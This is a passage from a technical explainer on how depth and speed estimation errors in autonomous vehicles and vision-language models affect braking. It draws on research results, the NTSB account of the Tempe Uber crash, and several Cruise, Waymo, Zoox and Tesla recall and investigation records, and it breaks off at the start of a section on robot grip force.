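A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 7 m/s², covers 6.9 m before the brakes act and 13.8 m afterwards, so it needs 20.7 m to stop. Suppose its system triggers braking when it estimates that a pedestrian is 25 m away. If the estimate is correct, the car stops 4.3 m short of the pedestrian. The system can overestimate the distance by up to 21% (25/20.7 = 1.21) before the car hits the pedestrian.

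Now suppose the system infers distance from apparent size and assumes that every pedestrian is 1.70 m tall. A child 1.10 m tall who seems to be 25 m away is really at 25 × 1.10/1.70 = 16.2 m. The speed at impact follows from

impact speed² = speed² − 2 × deceleration × (true distance − speed × reaction time)

which gives 8.0 m/s, or about 29 km/h. The same calculation for other heights gives these results:

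| True height | True distance when braking begins | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.70 m | 25.0 m | none |
| 1.40 m | 20.6 m | 5 km/h |
| 1.30 m | 19.1 m | 17 km/h |
| 1.20 m | 17.6 m | 24 km/h |
| 1.10 m | 16.2 m | 29 km/h |
| 1.00 m | 14.7 m | 33 km/h |

The car can stop in time only if the height is at least 1.41 m. Just below that height, the impact speed rises steeply because a braking car loses much of its speed in the last few metres. Reducing the height from 1.40 m to 1.30 m adds 12 km/h to the impact speed.

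This margin of error is smaller than the factor of 1.25 that tests of depth models usually allow. A distance estimate that is too long by that factor would pass, but the car would hit the pedestrian at 11 km/h.

The allowable error also depends on the road surface. If the car can brake at only 5 m/s², as it might on a wet road, it needs 26.2 m to stop, and braking at 25 m is too late even with a perfect distance estimate. To protect the child on a dry road, the car would have to brake at an apparent distance of 32 m, 11 m earlier than necessary for an adult of the assumed height. However, a car that often brakes unnecessarily puts the traffic behind it at risk.

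### Apparent size or position in the image

The example assumes that the system judges distance by apparent size. A network may instead use the point where the object touches the ground. A child's feet touch the ground where an adult's would, so a system that relied on this cue would judge the child's distance correctly.

MonoDepth, the network that van Dijk and de Croon examined in 2019, relied mainly on this cue. To show this, they cut cars out of photographs from KITTI, a widely used driving dataset, and pasted them into other street scenes at simulated distances of one to three times the original. In one set of pictures, both the car's size and its vertical position changed, as they would with a real change in distance. In a second set only the position changed, and in a third only the size.

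With both cues, the network's estimates followed the simulated distance closely. With position alone, they were slightly too long and more scattered. When only the size changed, the estimated distance did not change.

Such a network depends on a different learned physical prior, the usual height and angle of the camera. If the camera is 1.5 m above a flat road, the point where an object 50 m away touches the ground appears 1.72° below the horizon. If braking tips the car's nose down by 0.5°, everything in the image moves up. The contact point then appears only 1.22° below the horizon's usual position, and the estimated distance becomes 1.5 / tan(1.22°), or about 70 m. This overestimate is dangerous because it occurs while the car is braking, and a system that relied on it might ease off the brakes.

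For small angles, the error grows roughly with the square of the distance. In the 50 km/h example, an object that seems to be 25 m away is really 21.8 m away, which still leaves just enough room to stop. At 80 km/h, the car needs 46.4 m to stop. If it brakes when the object seems to be 50 m away, with the same 0.5° error, perhaps from a badly aligned camera, the true distance is 38.7 m and the car hits the object at 37 km/h.

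MonoDepth partly corrected for such tilts. Its estimate of the horizon moved on average by 60% of the true shift in unmodified images, and by 71% in images that van Dijk and de Croon cropped to imitate larger tilts. If it undercorrected by the same proportion for objects, a dip of 0.5° would make it estimate a distance of 50 m as about 55 to 57 m.

The network also had trouble with unfamiliar objects. A refrigerator and a dog pasted onto the road did not reliably appear in its depth map, which could show flat road in their place. The network could estimate the distance of an object missing from its training data only if there was a strong edge where the object met the ground.

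These findings come from one early network, and other systems behave differently. In *Exploring Geometric Consistency for Monocular 3D Object Detection*, Lian, Ye and colleagues (2021) repeated the pasting experiment with two networks that draw three-dimensional boxes around vehicles from a single image. Both cues changed the networks' estimates, but apparent size had the stronger effect. The detectors also became less accurate when both cues agreed and only the scene was new. For example, the average precision of one detector, CenterNet, fell from 49.9% to 36.2% for cars in the easiest category. Assessors therefore need to find out which cue a system uses, because that determines whether to test it with short pedestrians or a tilted camera.

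Vision-language models (VLMs) also use an object's apparent size and vertical position in the image to judge distance. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, by Zou and Marttinen (2026), tested 11 models on which of two objects was closer to the camera. In simulated scenes where both cues pointed to the right answer, Qwen3-VL-8B was correct 94.4% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 50.2%, about chance, when the farther object looked larger, and to 42.8% when the farther object was lower in the image. Vertical position was the more misleading cue for eight of the 11 models.

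In the pool of real photographs, the lower object was closer in 76.3% of clear cases and the larger object in 58.1%, so vertical position and size are both useful cues on average. The tests did not use driving scenes. Accuracy fell less in real photographs, where Qwen3-VL-8B still scored 75.0% when vertical position was misleading.

Zou and Marttinen also found that the model's internal values contained the correct depth order. A simple classifier trained to read the order from those values was right in 99.0% of the simulated scenes with misleading vertical positions. Strengthening this internal signal raised the model's own accuracy on those scenes from 42.8% to 71.4%. The same change had little effect on some other models and lowered the accuracy of the two Gemma models on real photographs.

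### What newer depth models have changed

A network that has learned to judge distance from one camera position misjudges it when a manufacturer mounts the camera elsewhere. Koledić, Petrović and colleagues demonstrated this in *GenDepth* (2023) by changing one camera setting at a time in a driving simulator. Lowering the camera from 1.5 m to 1.2 m or tilting it by 10° left the outlines of objects correct but made the estimated distances to the road and everything on it wrong.

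Their remedy, GenDepth, uses the known camera height, angle and lens settings to calculate how far away a flat road would be at each pixel. The network receives these distances as an extra input. It learned from simulated images taken from many camera positions and real KITTI images taken from only one.

Koledić and colleagues then tested the network on DDAD, a dataset from a different car. Its average relative error was 12.1%, compared with 37.8% for the older network Monodepth2, which had also learned from KITTI. The two datasets' cameras differ by only about 9 cm in height and 1.3° in angle, though their lens and image settings also differ. A network trained on DDAD itself, with measured distances, had an error of 8.0%.

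GenDepth handles a new camera position, but it needs the camera angle as an input. If the car dips under braking or a knock bends the camera mount, a person or another system has to measure the new angle.

*GVDepth* (Koledić, Petrović and colleagues, 2024), a later system from the same group, makes one estimate of distance from an object's size and another from the point where it touches the ground, then gives more weight to the estimate with the lower predicted uncertainty. The contact point usually transferred better between cars. Among models trained on data from Waymo's cars, one that relied on the contact point had an error of 8.3% on KITTI, compared with 18.2% for one that relied on size. When the training data came from DDAD, size was the better cue, with an error of 12.5% against 22.2%. The system's uncertainty about the contact-point estimate also rose when something hid the bottom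 of a car.

Combining the cues only partly corrects the error for the child. If the size cue puts the child at 1.55 times the true distance, the contact point gives the right distance, and the system weights them equally, the combined estimate is 27% too long. The car begins to brake at 19.6 m and hits the child at 14 km/h, half the original impact speed. To reduce the error further, the system would have to treat its size estimate as less certain for children.

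More recent metric depth models, which estimate distances in metres, are trained on images from many cameras and are meant to work with new ones without retraining. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested three of them, along with stereo systems, on KITScenes, a set of recordings from German cities with lidar measurements beyond 400 m. The table gives the average relative error, with the share of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance in brackets.

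| Model | Up to 100 m | 100 to 200 m | Beyond 200 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniDAC (one camera) | 39% (23%) | 33% (35%) | 57% (1%) |
| Depth Anything 3 (one camera) | 27% (51%) | 48% (11%) | 71% (1%) |
| MapAnything (one camera) | 15% (81%) | 52% (11%) | 78% (0%) |
| FoundationStereo (two cameras) | 13% (96%) | 17% (83%) | 18% (76%) |

MapAnything had the lowest overall error of the single-camera models, at 16%, because most measured points are close to the car. At 130 km/h, a car with the reaction time and braking assumed above needs 111 m to stop. The single-camera models are unreliable at that distance, but the overall score doesn't reflect this. An assessor should ask for errors at the distances where the vehicle has to begin braking.

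All three single-camera models underestimated the distance to faraway points. For a single braking decision, this error is on the safe side, though it makes unnecessary braking more likely. It can be dangerous when a system calculates speed from these distances.

Viewpoint still affects these general models. *AerialMetric* (2026), a drone study, reports that two of them, MoGe2 and UniDepthV2, became much less accurate when the camera rose from 80 m to 120 m above the ground. Training on aerial images largely fixed this for MoGe2, so the weakness seems to come from the range of viewpoints in the training data. Models for road vehicles continue to improve in smaller steps. *Foundation4D* (2026), a model that combines several car cameras, reduced the relative error of an earlier model, VGGT, by 2.2% within 10 m and by 7.7% beyond 60 m.

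Some developers now add such depth estimates to a VLM. *From Sight to Foresight* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answers questions about present and future distances in driving videos. One component corrects the scale of an initial depth estimate, but the design limits the size of the correction, so the component cannot fully correct larger errors.

### Three ways to obtain a speed

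A system can calculate another vehicle's speed from two distance estimates and the time between them. If each distance has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the error of the closing speed is

speed error = √2 × σ / time between estimates

With a distance error of σ = 0.5 m and 0.1 s between frames, the speed error is 7.1 m/s, or 25 km/h. Measuring over one second reduces it to 2.5 km/h, but a car at 50 km/h travels 13.9 m in that time. With a lidar distance error of 3 cm, the speed error after 0.1 s would be 1.5 km/h.

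The formula does not cover errors that change systematically with distance. Suppose a depth model estimates that a stopped lorry is 75 m away both when it is 150 m away and when it is 75 m away, a pattern consistent with the underestimates on KITScenes. The estimated average closing speed between those two moments is zero, so the lorry appears to be driving ahead at the car's speed. A car travelling at 130 km/h that recognised the danger only at 75 m would hit the lorry at 81 km/h.

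An error by a constant factor is less harmful, because it cancels when the system calculates the *time to collision* (distance divided by closing speed). A camera can even estimate this time without knowing any size:

time to collision = image height / growth of image height per second

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the 1.10 m child fills 44.0 pixels at 25 m and 46.6 pixels a tenth of a second later, when the car is 1.4 m closer. Dividing 46.6 pixels by the growth rate of about 26 pixels per second gives a time to collision of 1.8 s at the first frame. A car that braked at 1.8 s would start braking at 25 m for either a child or an adult and would stop in time. Because the image grows by only 2.6 pixels, an error of one pixel in that growth would change the result to 1.3 or 2.9 s, so the system needs sharp images or more time.

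Doppler radar measures speed without comparing successive distances, but it captures only motion along its line of sight. If a cyclist rides at 40 km/h at an angle of 60° to that line, the radar measures 20 km/h, and the system must estimate the motion across the line from tracking or from a prior.

The remaining option is to infer speed from appearance. A car in a traffic jam is probably slow, and one on an open road is probably fast. This can work without evidence of motion, but it fails for a vehicle that has broken down on an open road, because it would infer that the vehicle is moving fast.

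### "Speed in the Blind Spot"

In *Speed in the Blind Spot*, Winter, Englmeier and Flohr (2026) tested whether VLMs can estimate speeds from driving video. Using nuScenes, a public dataset from Boston and Singapore, they asked ten open-weight models for the speed of a marked vehicle, the current speed of the camera car, and the speed at which the camera car should be driving three seconds later. Each model received either one image or five taken half a second apart, except for one model that could accept only a single image.

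For each task, the models chose among "stopped" (below 1.8 km/h), "slow" (up to 18 km/h) and "moderate" (anything faster). They were scored by macro-F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms in each class, then averages the three class scores equally. Random answers in the true class proportions would score 33.3%. In a separate test, the models estimated speeds in km/h, and Winter and colleagues compared these estimates with the most accurate result possible from giving the same speed every time.

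| Task | Best class score | Lowest average error | Average error of a constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of another vehicle | 43.3% | 10.5 km/h | 11.7 km/h |
| Current speed of the camera car | 44.9% | 10.2 km/h | 10.5 km/h |
| Speed of the camera car after 3 s | 55.1% | 10.6 km/h | 10.7 km/h |

More than half of the other vehicles were standing still, so the best constant answer for their speed was 0.7 km/h. With five images, only two of the nine models had a lower average error than a program that always gave this answer. As in the cyclist example, giving typical values can keep the average error low, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the models judge fast vehicles. Assuming that the car would continue at its current speed predicted its future speed with an error of only 4.1 km/h.

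Winter and colleagues also ran intervention tests on six of the models. When they shuffled the earlier images but kept the current one in place, the scores usually changed little, even though speed depends on the order of the images. When the prompt gave the camera car's true speed, the models did much better at judging its current speed, with a best score of 82.0%. When the prompt gave a speed from the wrong class, the median score fell to 11% for current speed and 19% for future speed, both worse than random answers.

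Giving the models the camera car's true speed also distorted their estimates for other vehicles. Their estimates for the marked vehicle then had a median correlation of 0.84 with the camera car's speed and only 0.34 with the marked vehicle's own speed. The models gave the supplied value too much weight and even used it for the wrong vehicle, whereas models in the QuantiPhy tests often gave supplied values too little weight. Designers therefore cannot assume that a VLM will correctly use a measured speed it is given.

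The models contained some of the missing information, as in the experiments by Zou and Marttinen. Simple readouts of three models' internal values gave the camera car's speed with an average error of 4.7 to 5.8 km/h, compared with 10.2 to 16.8 km/h for the models' stated answers. The speeds of other vehicles were much harder to read out, so having the models report their internal information better would not be enough to fix those estimates.

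Further training on nuScenes reduced Qwen3-VL's average error from 10.4 to 2.9 km/h for the camera car's current speed, and from 15.5 to 8.8 km/h for other vehicles. Its score for classifying future speed rose from 51.4% to 72.4%, but it still scored 72.2% when the images were shuffled. The model had probably learned which speeds are typical for a scene rather than how to measure motion.

The models in the main test had roughly 4 to 10 billion parameters and no special training for driving. Winter and colleagues also tested Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model, which scored 29.7% on judging the speed of other vehicles before further training. A simple readout of its internal values scored 60.7%. The test did not use Alpamayo-1.5's separate component for driving actions, so the model's poor answers do not show that it would drive badly. More frames per second, more cameras or larger models might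 also improve results.

### How a speed error enters a safe-distance rule

An average error of 8.8 or 10.5 km/h becomes meaningful only in relation to a driving decision. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules that researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, provides one way to make the connection. Its rule for following another vehicle defines the gap a car needs if the vehicle in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can:

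minimum gap = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here v is the car's own speed, u is the speed of the vehicle in front, and ρ is the response time. The rule assumes that the car accelerates at no more than a during its response time and then brakes at b or harder, while the vehicle in front brakes at no more than B. The first three terms are the distance the car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the vehicle in front covers while stopping. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

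Suppose both vehicles seem to be driving at 50 km/h, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 7 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The car needs 23.0 m to stop and the vehicle in front needs 12.1 m, so the minimum gap is 11.0 m. If the vehicle in front is actually driving at 39.5 km/h, an error of 10.5 km/h, it stops within 7.5 m and the gap should be 15.5 m. The car is then 4.5 m too close, but its software classifies the gap as safe. If the vehicle in front is a microcar driving at 25 km/h, the correct gap is 20.0 m, almost twice the calculated 11.0 m.

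Overestimating the speed of the vehicle in front shortens the calculated gap more at higher speeds. For small errors, each km/h of overestimate removes u/B × 0.28 m from the gap, with u in metres per second. This is about 0.5 m at 50 km/h and 1.25 m at 130 km/h.

For an oncoming vehicle on the same path, the dangerous error is instead to underestimate its speed, because the gap must cover both vehicles' stopping distances and the underestimate makes it too short. Shrinkage causes both dangerous errors, because it makes unusually slow vehicles ahead seem faster and unusually fast oncoming vehicles seem slower.

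The formula does not account for perception errors in speed or distance. To allow for them, a designer can calculate the required gap using the lowest plausible speed for a vehicle in front, or the highest plausible speed for an oncoming one, and compare it with the shortest plausible distance. The designer needs an error limit that also holds for atypical cases, because many individual errors are larger than the average.

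### Children, e-scooters and unusual vehicles

The studies above do not report separate distance or speed errors for children, e-scooter riders or unusual vehicles. The KITScenes release has no 3D boxes around moving objects, so its distance errors cover all measured pixels, whether they show a road user or a wall. *GVDepth* compares errors by object class and reports good results for the contact-point cue across many classes, but a broad class such as "person" can combine adults with children. *Speed in the Blind Spot* pools all vehicle types in its scores.

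An autonomous car can underestimate the speed of an e-scooter rider because the rider stands upright and can look like a pedestrian, especially when a parked car hides the scooter. Suppose a rider is 10 m from the car's path and approaching it at 20 km/h. A system that assumes a walking speed of 5 km/h predicts that the rider will arrive in 7.2 s, but the rider arrives in 1.8 s. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 2.5 s to stop, so it could not stop before the rider reaches its path.

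Before a system can estimate a road user's speed, it has to recognise the road user and their direction of movement. In *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception*, Theodoridis, Brophy and colleagues (2025) asked vision-language models with fewer than 4 billion parameters simple questions about objects 5 to 50 m away, such as which way a pedestrian was walking. They chose small models because a car's computer has limited memory. The best model answered about 60% of the questions correctly, compared with about 85% for a small group of people.

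Errors in camera-based distance estimates matter most for vehicles that have no other range sensor. The best-known example is Tesla, which began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and relies on cameras to judge distance. Whether cameras alone can be safe enough is disputed.

An assessor can ask any manufacturer, including those that fit lidar or radar, for the missing figures. The distance figures would include the largest overestimate for pedestrians 1.0 to 1.4 m tall at the point where the car has to brake, both with the car level and with its nose down. The speed figures would include the errors for stopped vehicles on fast roads and for e-scooters crossing the car's path. The assessor can then put each figure into the stopping-distance or safe-distance formula to see whether the car would still stop in time.

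## Learning from crash investigations and recalls

Few outsiders see the error figures used in the stopping-distance and safe-distance formulas. Crash investigations and recall filings are the next best evidence because they describe how specific errors led to collisions. A reader can look for typical-value errors in them by checking what the sensors detected, what the software assumed, when that assumption stopped matching events, and what the repair changed.

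The best case to practise on is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, because investigators obtained detailed data from the car. A test car run by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates accidents and does not assign legal blame.

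### The Tempe crash, second by second

The car was a Volvo XC90 with lidar, radar and cameras, travelling at about 72 km/h in the right-hand lane. Its radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 m away. The system tracked her approximate position from then until the crash but did not correctly predict where she was going.

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its recent positions and from a typical goal for its class. By default, it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. It assigned no goal to an object of unknown type, labelled "other", and treated it as stationary. It also assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, although it could predict a crossing from the person's observed speed as long as it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Whenever an object's class changed, the software ignored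 all of the object's earlier positions.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
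| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, and until 1.2 seconds before impact it never predicted that she would enter the car's path. In one second, someone crossing at 1.4 m/s moves much farther than the usual lidar error of a few centimetres, so a short series of positions would have revealed the crossing. But the software discarded her earlier positions each time it changed her classification. It then predicted her path only from an assumption about how vehicles, bicycles or unknown objects normally behave. Just after a change of class, it would have predicted the same path for a bicycle being ridden along the lane and one being pushed across it.

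Of the three kinds of error described earlier, this was the one in which a system uses typical behaviour in place of a prediction. The prior may not have been learned. The NTSB describes the default goals as part of the system's design but does not explain whether engineers wrote them or a model learned them from data.

The speeds in the car's log suggest that it could have stopped just in time if its software had made a correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact. The car was then roughly 47 m away, and it needed about 42 m to stop from 72 km/h, with the software limiting braking to 7 m/s² and increases in braking to 5 m/s² each second. Instead, the software predicted that a bicycle would continue along the neighbouring lane. At 1.5 seconds, it detected that the object was partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around a stationary obstacle. It predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds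 before impact, when the car was about 22 m away.

### Why the car still did not brake

Uber had programmed the software to delay braking for one second whenever it detected an emergency, because engineers feared that false alarms would cause violent braking. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard, or the person in the driver's seat time to take over. If the hardest braking the software allowed could no longer prevent a collision, it would sound a warning and slow the car gently rather than brake hard to reduce the impact. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h, and most of its slowing before then was for a planned right turn.

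Removing the one-second delay alone would have reduced the impact speed only to about 56 km/h, because the system limited how quickly braking could build up. Uber later raised that limit from 5 to 20 m/s² per second, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 37 km/h. Both estimates use the simple motion formulas from the braking examples and assume that the pedestrian was still in the car's path.

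The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, not the classification errors. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards it, including from about six seconds before impact until one second before. The investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond.

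Uber had also removed several protections. About five months before the crash, it had reduced the crew from two people to one, and supervisors rarely checked the recordings from the camera facing the operator. Uber also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its braking system active, assuming ideal sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three.

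The NTSB also listed as contributing factors Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the woman's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs. Better path prediction, an attentive operator or the car's factory equipment might each have prevented the crash.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, so that it uses the object's measured motion instead of a value typical of the class. Uber also added crossing away from a crosswalk to the possible goals for pedestrians. This helps with jaywalkers but only lengthens the list of typical behaviours. The software would still have to rely on tracking for a person doing something not on the list.

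In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software classified the woman correctly at 88 m and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The company had changed its sensor processing, prediction and braking together, so the simulation does not show how much each change contributed.

### Three recalls for wrong predictions

A manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its vehicles files a recall report with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For a robotaxi company, a recall usually means a software update to cars it owns. In the following three cases, the companies installed the update before they filed the report.

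Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) concerns a driverless car that ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco on 23 March 2023. The car had detected both sections of the bus as the bus pulled out from a stop. The rear section then hid the front one, and the bus slowed down. The software inferred that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear section would follow it, so the car braked too late.

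The assumption failed when the bus began to slow with its rear section still in front of the car. According to Cruise, a software release in January 2023 introduced the fault, which affected 300 driving systems. The company installed an update two days after the collision and determined that the scenario would not recur, but it did not say what the update changed. It is therefore unclear whether the new software gives more weight to the visible section or only adds a special rule for articulated buses, a difference that could affect how it handles other unfamiliar vehicles that are partly hidden.

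On 11 December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was driving in a central turning lane, and the pickup stuck out into the lane beside it. Several minutes later, a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) states that the company's software may have wrongly predicted the motion of a towed vehicle that was persistently out of line with the vehicle towing it. This wording suggests, but does not prove, that the software predicted the pickup would fall into line behind the truck or travel in the direction it was facing.

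As the second collision shows, cars with the same software are likely to repeat the same mistake until someone updates them, whereas two human drivers who meet the same strange vehicle may judge it differently. Waymo updated its 444 affected vehicles between 20 December and 12 January, and entered "not reported" as the cause.

Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes the opposite mistake, in which the software expected another vehicle to keep moving but it stopped. On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas collided with a passenger car. The defect arises when a vehicle creeps out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stops. A robotaxi travelling above 40 mph (64 km/h) could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the vehicle would continue into the lane, and plan its path around that prediction.

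The seemingly cautious prediction that another car would pull out contributed to this collision. The robotaxi may have steered towards space that it expected the other car to vacate, but Zoox does not describe the manoeuvre. The speed threshold makes sense because a slower car has more time to correct a wrong prediction. With the reaction time and braking assumed earlier, a car needs about 32 m to stop from 64 km/h but 21 m from 50 km/h. Before it had a repair, Zoox resumed driverless service first in areas where its cars stayed below 40 mph. It updated all 270 vehicles by 17 April.

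The word "confident" suggests that the software was poorly calibrated. If it had treated stopping as a serious possibility, it could have chosen a path that was safe in either case. But the cause field in the Zoox filing only restates the defect, and gives neither the probabilities nor an explanation of how the software arrived at them.

These three cases are mainly errors in predicting motion rather than measuring distance. None of the companies reports that a sensor got the other vehicle's position wrong. The filings do not show how much a learned prior was responsible, because they do not describe the training data or how the prediction software works. A hand-written rule or a tracking fault could have caused the same collisions.

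### Detecting a hazard and responding wrongly

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. Better perception would not necessarily have helped, because the software had already recognised the hazard and then responded wrongly.

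The vehicles may still have lacked a measurement of depth, since a sensor on the roof detects the surface of the water and not the road beneath it. Waymo left the cause blank and does not mention whether the software estimated depth. As an interim remedy for 3,791 vehicles, the company narrowed the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which a system is designed and permitted to operate. It restricted driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. This protects the cars but does not improve how they assess water, and it depends on knowing where floods are likely.

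Even a company's own description of a defect does not always separate perception errors from decision errors. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers cars that drove into construction zones on freeways. Waymo attributes this to wrongly giving priority to other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the zone. The list of repairs is more informative. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority, and slows the car when it detects that it *may* be in one, which lets the car respond safely before it is certain.

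Other faults are failures of detection rather than prediction. Zoox filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) after an e-scooter rider hit a stationary robotaxi and fell beside it. The robotaxi then began to move but did not touch the rider. Zoox found that its software could lose track of a person lying next to a stopped or very slow car. The filing identifies the fault, whereas a headline such as "robotaxi failed to respond to e-scooter rider" would fit either this detection failure or an underestimate of the rider's speed.

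### Camera-based driving in poor visibility

NHTSA's largest current investigation in this area concerns Tesla's camera-only Full Self-Driving (FSD). Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise. NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in glare, fog or airborne dust, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, the investigation covers 3,203,754 vehicles, and this stage often precedes a recall.

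By the time of the upgrade, the regulator had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. The alleged defect is that the software fails to detect when visibility is too poor for its cameras, and so does not warn the driver in time. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in each of which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has since updated the detection of poor visibility, but by its own analysis the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes.

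These findings show missing detections and late warnings, but they do not include the software's estimates of distance or speed. Typical-value errors may also have occurred, because an estimate depends most on the prior when the evidence is poor. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2 July 2026) requires Tesla to provide figures that would help to settle the question: how far away FSD can detect and classify objects, and how accurately it measures relative speed, in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Tesla must also provide all material related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us".

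The Chinese technology outlet 快科技, relaying a report by Electrek, wrote in *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026) that Tesla had until 12 August to reply to NHTSA or face daily fines. It added that NHTSA is examining a 2024 change that turned the visibility warning from red to yellow and removed its sound. Public reports up to early December 2026 mention neither a recall nor a decision to close the case, so the allegation remains unproven.

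### What incident records leave out

The number of vehicles in a recall does not show how often a fault occurs. Cruise recalled 300 systems and put the share with the defect at 100%, because all of them ran the same software, but it knew of only one collision. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how often the cars had followed an articulated bus whose front section disappeared from view. None of the three prediction recalls includes that kind of figure. In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA does request monthly mileage for each driving mode, which would at least allow a calculation of crashes per mile.

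Crash investigations and recalls mostly leave out near misses. Before the Tempe crash, Uber had recorded 37 crashes and incidents with its cars in autonomous mode. In 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car, and none involved hitting a pedestrian. Yet operators told the NTSB that they had met people crossing away from crosswalks, and the company trained them for it. Those encounters were a warning that was missing from the crash list. Waymo's construction-zone filing is unusually helpful because it counts 13 entries into closed areas in April and May 2026, whether or not the car hit anything.

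A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. If an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 50,000 trips, that is about one in 17,000. Probably nobody crossed in front of the car on most of those trips, so they tested this weakness even less.

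Some crashes may also be missing from the record. Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. Even when a crash is known, the public may not learn its cause. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal crash for which Tesla reported that its driver assistance was on, but the published record is redacted. A month later, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described three more fatal crashes, drawn from similar federal records. "Engaged" means only that the system was on, not that it caused the crash or that perception played a part.

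A completed recall does not prove that the repair works. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns cars that stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo finished updating the fleet by 17 November 2025, but most of the incidents NHTSA identified in its investigation happened after that date, according to A News's *US safety regulator opens probe following reports of burn injuries* (2026). NHTSA therefore opened a review of the remedy on 6 November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* mentions a separate NHTSA investigation into a Waymo that hit a child in Santa Monica in January.

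### Robotaxi crash rates

Incident reports leave out uneventful journeys, so they can make a system look more dangerous than it is. Crash rates correct for this. One widely reported recent figure is Waymo's own claim to be 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians, based on 170 million miles (270 million km) without a driver. The Los Angeles Times, in *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, repeats the claim without explaining how severe a crash had to be to count, or how Waymo matched its routes with those of human drivers. Both choices can change the result considerably.

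If the figure is right, it is strong evidence that Waymo's cars handle ordinary pedestrians well, and the recalls above do not contradict it. But the average may hide poor performance with unusual pedestrians, as it did with the e-bikes. Suppose atypical cases make up 1% of the pedestrian crashes that human drivers have. A fleet that was 21 times safer than humans in the other 99%, but three times more dangerous in that 1%, would have 0.99/21 + 0.01 × 3 = 0.077 times as many pedestrian crashes as human drivers, which also makes it 13 times safer overall.

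Even in 170 million miles, a type of crash that happens once every 100 million miles on average has an 18% chance of not appearing at all. To rule out a hidden weakness, Waymo would have to publish separate rates for groups such as small children or people pushing bicycles, and for some of these groups there would still be too few crashes to compare.

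## Setting grip force in household robots

The error a robot hand can tolerate in its grip force depends on the smallest force that will hold an object and the largest that won't damage it. A camera measures neither force, so a robot with only a camera must rely on how heavy and slippery similar objects usually are.

When two fingers hold an object from opposite sides, the lower limit is

force per finger ≥ margin × mass × g / (2 × friction coefficient)

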